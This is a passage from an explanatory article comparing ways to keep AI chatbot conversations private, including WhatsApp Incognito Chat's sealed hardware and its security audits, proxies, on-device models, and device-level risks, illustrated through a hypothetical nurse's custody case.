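The fingerprint proves which program is running, but that program could still copy messages. The log is meant to guard against this, because Meta can't switch programs without recording the change where outsiders may notice it. Meta has also promised to let eligible researchers inspect the programs. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private, but says these contain no code.

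An outside relay also hides the user's network address from Meta. WhatsApp can still see that someone opened Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

### What the reviewers found

The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that would have made the proof worthless. In one, the machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message, and the fingerprint would still have passed the phone's check.

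The original design also left out the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into a sealed machine once could have saved its proof and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems listed in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones. The list includes two ways that changing encryption keys could have revealed who users were. A separate review by NCC Group, another security firm, found 21 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider describes that review's overall verdict as favourable, with warnings about what the system depends on.

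These results give more assurance about the basic idea than about any particular version of it. Both firms finished their work before Incognito Chat existed, when WhatsApp used the system for tasks such as summarising messages. Trail of Bits warns that sophisticated physical attacks on the hardware remain possible, and Meta's threat model excludes collusion with the companies that make its chips.

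Google's system has had a similar review. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once that their traffic is hard to separate. NCC Group (2025) acknowledged gaps in its coverage of some components, including the relay, and Google said tools for deeper independent checks were still to come. The system extends the AI features of mobile devices, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). It doesn't change the terms for the ordinary Gemini chats that Google stores in users' accounts.

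### What leaves the sealed machine

Even a sealed model may send out details of a conversation when it searches the web. If the nurse asks about current custody law, WhatsApp's model can write a search query and send it, unencrypted, through Meta's ordinary systems to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach her identity, and it allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. But a query like "custody nurse Crohn's disease assault Ashby Wisconsin" is only about half that length and could still identify her. She can turn off web search beforehand or read the queries after they are sent.

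Assistants that carry out tasks have more reason to send information to other parties. Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* considers an assistant that plans a business dinner by going through recent conversations, finding a restaurant that suits everyone's diet and booking a table. Even if the assistant's processing is private, the restaurant has to receive the booking.

Incognito Chat has other drawbacks. Users can't return to past conversations, and at launch it accepted only text and declined or redirected some subjects, according to Quartz (2026). A user who wants to discuss an assault might run into those limits.

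Duck.ai combines a proxy with sealed hardware for two free models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. Tinfoil, which hosts them, can't see the prompts or replies. Uploaded images and files are an exception to the sealing, because DuckDuckGo sends them to an outside firm that checks for child sexual abuse material. A photograph of the nurse's blood test would go to that firm with her name on it, though the firm doesn't keep files it hasn't flagged.

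In principle, a company could avoid special hardware by computing on encrypted text. Pham and colleagues consider this too expensive for normal use.

### Models on the user's own device

If the nurse runs a model on her own computer and keeps it offline, no company receives the conversation. There is no account to subpoena, no reviewer to read the conversation and no copy in a data centre to leak. She still has to trust her computer and the software she installs.

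The main obstacle to running a model on one's own device is its size. When heavily compressed, each parameter takes up about half a byte, so Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop can provide. The 120 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b need about 60 gigabytes, more than nearly all phones and most laptops have. Smaller models need less memory but tend to make more mistakes.

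Liu thinks that downloadable models can already handle most people's personal questions, leaving perhaps 10 or 20 that need a stronger one. This is a developer's impression, and Liu doesn't say whether the hard questions are the medical and legal ones, where a mistake does the most harm. An offline model also can't look up a recent change in Wisconsin custody law.

The nurse can get a rough idea of the gap before she installs anything. Duck.ai offers both of these downloadable models and Claude Haiku 5.5, so she could put the general version of her custody question to each and compare the answers. This wouldn't test the strongest commercial models, and she might miss a confidently worded mistake that her lawyer would recognise.

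Liu and Chi propose splitting the work between two models. A private model, running on the user's device or in sealed hardware, would hold all the user's information and act as a trusted intermediary. When a task required a stronger model, the private one would send it only the necessary part of the problem, through an anonymous connection. For the nurse, the private model could keep the whole story and send the stronger one only a question about how Wisconsin judges treat a parent's long-term illness. This would restore some of the continuity that proxies take away, but it depends on the weaker model correctly choosing what to leave out.

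### The device itself

None of these measures protects a message that is read as she types it. Spyware on her phone would capture the text before any encryption, and an ordinary writing aid could too. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group EFF, says that the grammar checker Grammarly collects and stores much of what people type while using it. If the nurse had such an add-on in her browser, she could send her message through a careful proxy and still give another company a copy. The guide recommends reviewing the add-ons on a device and removing any that pose a risk.

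A conversation still saved on her laptop also remains open to discovery, whichever service she used.

The table takes each measure by itself and assumes that she sends the same detailed message every time.

| Measure | Provider | Courts, police and opponents | Stranger with only the text | Someone who knows her | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out her name | Almost no protection, because the account identifies her | Almost none | Some, because the stranger has to work out whom the details fit | Almost none | None |
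| Temporary chat or deletion | Little while the company keeps a copy | Some once all copies are gone | Good if the text is gone before a leak | Good against someone looking through her chat history | No record to return to; legal risk if she deletes evidence |
| Training opt-out | None | None | Prevents a future model from repeating the chat | Same as for a stranger | None |
| No account, or a throwaway one | Some, but network and device details remain | Some, mainly delay | None beyond leaving out her name | Little | Fewer features and less continuity |
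| Proxy | Hides the account but not the text | Good at the model company, none on her device | None beyond leaving out her name | Little | Trust in the proxy; less continuity |
| Sealed hardware | Strong if the seal holds, except for web searches | Strong at the company, none for copies on her device | Strong | Good once the messages have disappeared | Fewer models and features |
| Model on her own device | Complete if it stays offline | None if they obtain the device and the chat is still on it | Strong unless someone copies her files | None on an unlocked device with saved chats | Weaker answers; a capable computer |
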